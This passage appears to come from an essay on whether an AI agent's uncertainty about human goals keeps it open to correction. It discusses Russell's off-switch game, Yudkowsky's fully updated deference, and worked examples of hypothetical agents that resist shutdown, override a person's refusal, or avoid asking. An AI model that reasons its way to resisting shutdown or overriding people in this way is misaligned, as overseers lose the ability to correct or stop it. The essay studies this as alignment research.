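The case for caution therefore depends mostly on distrust of the posterior. Suppose the bad outcome is really worth −500, but the designer's prior rules out anything below −5. The ordinary agent still calculates a mean of 0.4 and goes ahead, although the true mean is about −49. A cautious agent refuses, even though it underestimates the danger a hundredfold. But caution helps only if the agent is somewhat unsure. The robot whose camera registers a pond as a lawn has little uncertainty, so subtracting two standard deviations lowers its estimate by only 0.4 points.

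Golden Handcuffs deals with the same distrust by widening the prior. Once the prior includes a large enough loss, an agent that maximises the mean already acts cautiously. An advantage of this approach is that the designer states the assumed worst outcome as a single number, L, which other people can question.

Acting cautiously also tends to keep the robot uncertain. If the delivery robot goes round every pond and nobody comments, its standard deviation for water stays at 1, and it is still taking the long way years later. A robot that can ask someone the next day, as in the previous section, needs to take the detour only once.

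An agent that cannot ask would need some other way to tell opportunities from dangers. Ebtekar and Cohen note that methods that are optimistic about opportunities and pessimistic about dangers need extra assumptions about the environment. They suggest using more powerful or more adventurous mentors, if formal verification can show they are safe. In their model, a mentor's example does eventually relax the limits on what the agent may do. If L is 1,000 times the minimum that the theorem requires for some event, the agent may bring it about only after it has happened at least 36 times, so someone else would have to cause the first 36 occurrences, even if the event is beneficial.

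## Whether uncertainty about new situations keeps an agent open to correction

A robot that asks about every pond might still resist being switched off. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it, modify it or shut it down, and the first requirement in Nayebi (2026) is that the agent shuts down when asked. Russell expects uncertainty about the reward to make agents corrigible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that it will not, because of a problem he calls fully updated deference.

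### The objection and Russell's reply

In an interview that Maggie Jackson recounts in Skeptic's *AI and Uncertainty*, Russell says that a machine's uncertainty about human objectives "is permanent" and that people are not born with fixed reward functions either. This is hard to reconcile with his book, where Robbie grows confident and eventually stops deferring. The two statements can both be true if each doubt goes away but new ones replace it, either because new situations arise or because people change, but Russell doesn't say which he means.

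In a 2022 exchange that Astral Codex Ten published, Yudkowsky replies that an agent can stop asking while it is still uncertain. It stops when it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its remaining doubts and be worth getting. It can also predict that it will stop, which gives it a reason to protect itself now.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* gives the original argument. A machine assigns equal probability to three reward functions and starts to pursue the first. Its programmers then move towards the off switch, so it rules out the first function. Suppose pursuing the right function scores 100, pursuing a wrong one scores 0, and leaving people to themselves scores 60. Guessing between the other two functions is worth 50 on average, and a compromise between them might be worth 40. The machine shuts down because that leaves people to themselves, which is worth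 60.

But the machine may also be able to prevent the shutdown, find out which function is right, and then pursue it. If it expects to identify the right one 95 per cent of the time, this option is worth 95. Resisting is the better choice at any reliability above 60 per cent, provided that resisting does not itself reduce the payoff.

Arbital goes further and argues that a sufficiently intelligent machine would behave as if it had already updated. That is too strong as a general claim, because a machine that expects to learn the answer next week is still uncertain today and may have plenty to ask in the meantime. Expecting the answer does, however, give it a reason to make sure it is still running next week.

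Russell replies by applying the off-switch game to a machine whose proposed action is to do nothing and keep observing. He sees no problem if that action is guaranteed to be harmless. Otherwise, the machine does best to announce the action and let a person veto it.

This reply works if the person never errs. Someone who knew that resistance would lead to 95 instead of 60, and who judged by the same reward function as the machine, would not press the switch. If she presses it anyway, a machine that trusts her judgement should conclude that its plan is worth less than 60. It has reason to resist only if it thinks she is mistaken or is judging by something other than its reward function. Arbital's example allows for the second possibility, because it assumes only that what people pursue does fairly well under the machine's reward function, not that the two are the same.

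### Whether the objection is really about priors

In Astral Codex Ten's illustration, a machine believes that people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour. It asks which colour they like, is told "red", kills everyone and makes red paperclips. Russell objects that this could happen only if the designers had given zero probability to everything else people might want. He adds that a slightly wrong prior can do little harm. If pursuing the nearest available reward function gives people 99.9 per cent of the possible value, they are probably still far better off than they would be on their own.

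Astral Codex Ten argues that the objection holds even for a reward function that differs from the true one by 0.1 per cent. But a small error in the function can cause a large loss of value. A robot that mistakes water for grass can be right about 99.9 per cent of the ground and still drive into a pond. Russell's figure describes the outcome, so it relies on the error being harmless.

Yudkowsky expects harmful misspecification. He predicts that under any learning rule people now know how to state, the machine's average reward function will still be far from human values when further evidence is no longer worth gathering. He doesn't prove this, and the examples of misspecification in earlier sections show only that it can happen.

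Some defenders of reward uncertainty have developed Russell's point. Suppose the true reward function is one of the three that the machine considers. If the machine refuses to shut down because it expects to do better than people under all three, and its beliefs are accurate, then refusing is better for people. If its beliefs are inaccurate, the fault lies in its prior or its reasoning, and designers would have to deal with such faults under almost any approach. On this view, the problem of fully updated deference combines two more basic problems, misspecification and the possibility that developers will favour machines that act effectively over machines whose beliefs are accurate.

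Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agrees that the difficulty is learning the right values, but he doesn't think this makes the proposal work. Many researchers doubt that anyone can design a procedure for learning what people want, even from unlimited data. They were interested in corrigibility because it might let people recover if the procedure learned the wrong values. An argument that assumes the prior contains the truth leaves out the case they were worried about.

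Christiano allows that someone could still be optimistic about reward uncertainty in one case, if the machine will take a long time to learn everything it can. A steady supply of unfamiliar situations would be one reason to expect this.

### Whether new situations keep arriving

Suppose the chance of the delivery robot meeting a new kind of ground on its nth trip is 10/(n + 9). The robot meets about 47 new kinds in its first thousand trips and only about 69 more in the next 999,000. By the millionth trip the chance is 1 in 100,000. New kinds never stop turning up, so the robot will always have another reason to ask eventually, but on nearly all of its trips it has none.

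The robot may have little to ask about even on a new kind of ground, because it can learn general rules. Suppose it knows the worth of 50 kinds almost exactly, and they average 1. It should then expect the 51st to be worth about 1. If the standard deviation of the known worths is 1, the margin of error on that estimate is 1.01, and a question would be useful. If the standard deviation is only 0.1, the margin is 0.10, and the robot will cross without asking. Unlike the designer's hunch that water resembles road, this confidence comes from evidence. But it assumes that the 51st kind is a typical member of the same group, so the robot would learn little about water from 50 kinds of dry land.

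A capable agent can also ask about new situations before it encounters them. Reddy and colleagues used their method, ReQueST, to ask people about traps before any agent had come near one. An agent that does this on a large scale could answer most of its future questions early, and then be confident in situations that are new to everybody else.

Arbital considers a related fix, in which designers make the agent believe that no observation of people could show which reward function is right. But if people's behaviour has no connection with the right answer, the agent has no reason to defer to them either. Local confidence avoids this problem because people's behaviour in the new situation would be informative but hasn't happened yet. This works only while the agent can't get the same information in advance.

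Changes in what people want are a more dependable source of doubt. Suppose a preference drifts as it did in the earlier example based on Losey and O'Malley's filter, where the robot's standard deviation levelled off at 0.31. If the robot's best guess of an action's value is 1 and the evidence then stops, the gain from asking someone who never errs is only about 0.00005 at first. After about 25 rounds without evidence the gain reaches 0.01, so a robot that subtracts 0.01 for each question would start asking again. Under this assumption the uncertainty is permanent, although the robot acts without permission much of the time. The designer has to choose the rate of drift. If the rate is too low, the robot goes too long without asking, and it cannot easily detect this while it gets no evidence.

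A commenter on Gillen (2025), *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, gives the clearest statement of the local-confidence answer. The commenter argues that if society changes and an agent faces a situation unlike any it has learned from, it should form new hypotheses and gather evidence until it has fully updated there too. Jeremy Gillen agrees that an agent that learns from a correction is behaving corrigibly, but denies that it has the property researchers want, because after enough updates it stops accepting corrections, regardless of any mistakes its designers made. The commenter grants that the agent will eventually treat people as just another source of data, and thinks this is reasonable once it understands human values at least as well as people can explain them. So the two largely agree about what the agent will do, but disagree about whether anyone should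 rely on it having learned correctly.

### When people have no settled view

The situations newest to an agent are often new to people too. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses Russell's example of a machine whose plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange, an outcome few people have a considered opinion about.

Suppose that people, once they have had time to think, are equally likely to value the plan at +30 or −10. If the machine goes ahead today, the expected value is 10. If it asks today and people's first reactions are wrong 40 per cent of the time, following their answer has an expected value of 7. If it waits until they have made up their minds and then asks, the expected value is 13, after subtracting 2 for the delay. So the machine should wait before asking. A machine that compared only acting today with asking today would go ahead, and nobody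 could restore the blue sky afterwards.

Waiting is worthwhile here because people will eventually form a view. If the machine expects that they never will, its uncertainty gives no protection, because it has nothing to learn by waiting. It then acts on the average value of +10 and turns the sky orange.

There may also be no single answer. Astral Codex Ten observes that people can want something under one description and oppose it under another, and that their considered wishes differ from their impulses. Someone has to decide how a machine should interpret such conflicts before it can learn from them. The forum post *a conflict between ai alignment and philosophical competence* argues that philosophers and alignment researchers do not know what values are, and that the right attitude for now is confusion or uncertainty. A designer who shares that uncertainty can't simply give the machine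 a correct model of how hesitant people choose.

Neth notes that a machine might change a person's preferences by asking about a proposal, and that it might then have an incentive to make those preferences easier to satisfy. Someone who has never thought about orange skies is probably easier to sway than someone choosing a hotel.

Asking people about new situations can still be useful. In the earlier example of an action worth +1 or −5, asking remained worthwhile until people were wrong about 36 per cent of the time. If people answer correctly whenever they have a settled view and otherwise guess, they need a settled view in only about 29 per cent of such cases for asking to be worthwhile. A family may never have discussed where to put a left-handed guest's fork, but it can work out a sensible answer in a few seconds. Sensible answers are hardest to find for large, strange and permanent changes,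 where mistakes also do the most harm.

### Why an agent might ask and still resist shutdown

The machine in the paperclip story asked a question and used the answer, but it did not let anyone stop it. Neth distinguishes learning, where an agent hears a person's answer and then chooses freely, from deferring, where the agent has to do what the person says.

In his version of the hotel example, the robot considers every value of the booking from −10 to +90 equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40. If the person's reply misrepresents her real preference with probability ε, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which falls below 40 when ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. Above that figure, the robot is willing to listen but will book regardless of her answer. If ε is 2 per cent and she refuses, the robot calculates a 16 per cent chance that she would actually like the hotel. Booking against her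 wishes is still worth about +2.8 on average, because the possible gains are much larger than the possible losses.

Neth is right that this is a failure of the guarantee, but the threshold depends strongly on how unsure the robot is. With Russell's original range of −40 to +60, deferring remains better until ε reaches about 31 per cent. An agent that is properly unsure about new situations therefore keeps deferring despite a good deal of human error in them. Neth replies that designers would have to get the prior right to ensure this, and he sees no reason to think that is easier than writing down the right reward function.

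Accepting a shutdown is a larger concession than accepting a veto on one action, because it affects everything the agent would have done afterwards, and most of that is familiar. Suppose a robot expects its future work to be worth +100, but sees a 1 in 10,000 chance that it has badly misunderstood its ordinary duties and the work would be worth −100. People always order a shutdown if it has misunderstood, and order one by mistake 1 per cent of the time if it hasn't. After the order, the robot puts the chance of a misunderstanding at about 1 per cent, so it still values carrying on at about +98 and has a reason to resist. Its doubts about unfamiliar situations, such as ponds, don't affect this calculation. The robot resists because it is confident about familiar situations, which is half of what local confidence is meant to provide.

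The same robot would accept a short pause. If a pause loses the robot 1 point but lets people repair any misunderstanding, the robot gains 200 points in about 1 per cent of cases, or roughly 2 points on average. So uncertainty can give the robot a reason to accept minor, reversible forms of correction long after it has stopped giving it a reason to accept permanent shutdown.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* reaches a similarly mixed conclusion. The usual model assumes that the game is played once, the person is rational and feedback is free. The paper finds that minor changes to these assumptions can produce agents that resist correction. But it also finds nearly corrigible behaviour that might prevent the worst outcomes, and suggests treating corrigibility as a matter of degree.

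*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a related danger during training. An agent that has only partly learned its intended goal will often have a reason to avoid further changes to the goal it has, because most goals are better served by an agent that keeps pursuing them. The agent would still have this reason if it were unsure how to achieve its current goal.

### When an agent would rather not know

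Neth also argues that an agent may not want to learn at all. The off-switch result resembles I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected reward and is certain to update by Bayes' rule.

The first assumption fails for cautious agents. Suppose an action is worth +1, with a 1 per cent chance of being worth −5 instead, and a robot judges its options by the average of the worst 10 per cent of cases. The action scores 0.4 and doing nothing scores 0, so the robot acts. Now suppose it can first consult someone who is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If she objects, the chance of harm rises to about 8 per cent and the action's score falls to −4, so the robot won't act. But most of her objections are mistaken, and heeding a mistaken one loses the +1. Judged in advance by the same rule, asking first scores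 −0.05, compared with 0.4 for acting without asking, so the robot prefers not to ask.

An agent that maximises the mean would at worst be indifferent to hearing her opinion, since it could always ignore what she said. The rules from the previous section that make an agent careful about what it doesn't know can therefore also make it avoid learning more about it.

Good's second assumption is doubtful for any real machine, which can at best approximate Bayes' rule. Neth argues that a sophisticated agent would know that its own updating might go wrong. If there is any chance of this, there is some situation in which the agent should reject free information. Neth doesn't estimate how often such situations would arise, and they might be rare. He responds that a single refusal to defer could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible, and that nobody has shown refusals to be unlikely.

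### Confident mistakes in new situations

Local confidence protects people only if the agent is unsure in the situations where it is wrong. The robot that registers water as grass and the robot with the programming error in Carey's game are both sure in those situations.

The commenter on Gillen's essay thinks a good Bayesian would recover. If people give the agent about 30 bits of evidence that it should shut down, it should suspect that it has overlooked a hypothesis, since the alternative is a coincidence of about one in a billion. This response is sensible and resembles the check that Bobu and colleagues gave their robot arm, but whether it works depends on how much evidence people can provide.

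Suppose the agent thinks that a person always objects to a harmful action and objects to a good one by mistake one time in a hundred. Each objection then provides about 6.6 bits of evidence that the action is harmful, and five independent objections provide more than 30. But if the agent also sees a 1 per cent chance that something has misled everyone at once, no number of objections can provide more than 6.6 bits in total. An agent that started with odds of a billion to one that its action was good would still have odds of about ten million to one even if everyone objected.

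A belief in shared error is plausible, because people often make the same mistakes, especially about things they have never encountered. An agent with an accurate choice model would sometimes be right to override them. But an agent with an inaccurate choice model does the same calculation and is just as confident.

Arbital concludes that the agent would have to believe that its reasoning about human values leads to the wrong answer even after it has taken people's objections into account, and that shutting down is therefore best. Ordinary Bayesian agents don't think this way, because they expect to do better by acting on their latest beliefs. Arbital compares this kind of doubt to Death in Damascus, a decision theory puzzle in which whatever a person decides turns out to be the wrong choice, but it offers no working design for such an agent.

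### Protecting the uncertainty, or doing without it

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, consider agents that can modify how they learn. Such an agent might keep performing well while becoming less responsive to correction. They propose making uncertainty about human goals a part of the agent that it cannot modify.

This could mean that evidence cannot reduce the uncertainty, in which case the agent never learns what people want and, as with the orange sky, has no reason to ask. It could also mean only that the agent cannot disable the mechanism by which it doubts and updates. This version is more useful because the agent can still learn, but ordinary learning can then end its questions, as Yudkowsky describes.

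An experiment by Wang and colleagues gives only slight support to the concern about lost responsiveness. They trained one simple classifier up to a fixed limit and let another continue past it. The two were almost equally accurate, at 91.7 and 91.5 per cent. The same correction then improved the first by 0.50 percentage points and the second by 0.44, a difference much smaller than the reported spreads of 0.39 and 0.33. Neither classifier modified itself or had beliefs about human goals, and Wang and colleagues call the study a toy illustration.

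Other researchers no longer rely on uncertainty to produce deference. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an agent five objectives, including deferring to people and preserving their access to the off switch. Ordinary task reward comes last, and the weights are so far apart that no amount of task reward can make up for a loss on the other objectives. The agent then has a reason to accept shutdown even when it is sure that shutdown is a mistake. Max Harms, whose proposal Gillen discusses, would give the agent the sole goal of empowering the people in charge of it without manipulating them.

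These designs need the agent's idea of deference to carry over to situations unlike its training, though they do not need the agent to remain uncertain about its reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives a limit on the chance of a safety violation that holds even when the agent has learned each objective imperfectly, but the limit depends on how large the errors are. Gillen compares developers to a shipbuilder who can test only on a lake and must predict how the ship will behave in an ocean storm. Developers can observe that an agent defers in familiar situations, but they have little evidence about whether it will defer in new ones.

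### What each side has to assume

New situations keep an agent corrigible only if its prior includes what people want, or something close enough to lead to similar results. The agent must recognise a situation as new, and must not have already settled it through general rules or hypothetical questions. People must have a view about the situation, or be able to form one before the agent acts. The agent must also value their answer and treat their objections as strong evidence. For it to accept shutdown as well as answers to its questions, it must think that people rarely order a shutdown by mistake, or that stopping would lose little.

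Yudkowsky's conclusion requires that the agent expects to learn enough to do better than the people who want to stop it, and that it can resist them. The agent doesn't have to become certain, and new situations don't have to stop arriving. For the result to be a disaster and not merely a loss of control, what the agent ends up pursuing must also be far from what people want. In *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, a commenter who does not find the objection very compelling still agrees that uncertainty about the reward makes a difference only while there is information left to gain.

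Uncertainty gives an agent a good reason to ask before it acts when its prior includes the truth but its evidence doesn't yet cover the situation it faces. This case falls between the two sets of assumptions. If the prior excludes the truth, the agent may never have that reason, and once the evidence has resolved the uncertainty, the agent no longer has it.
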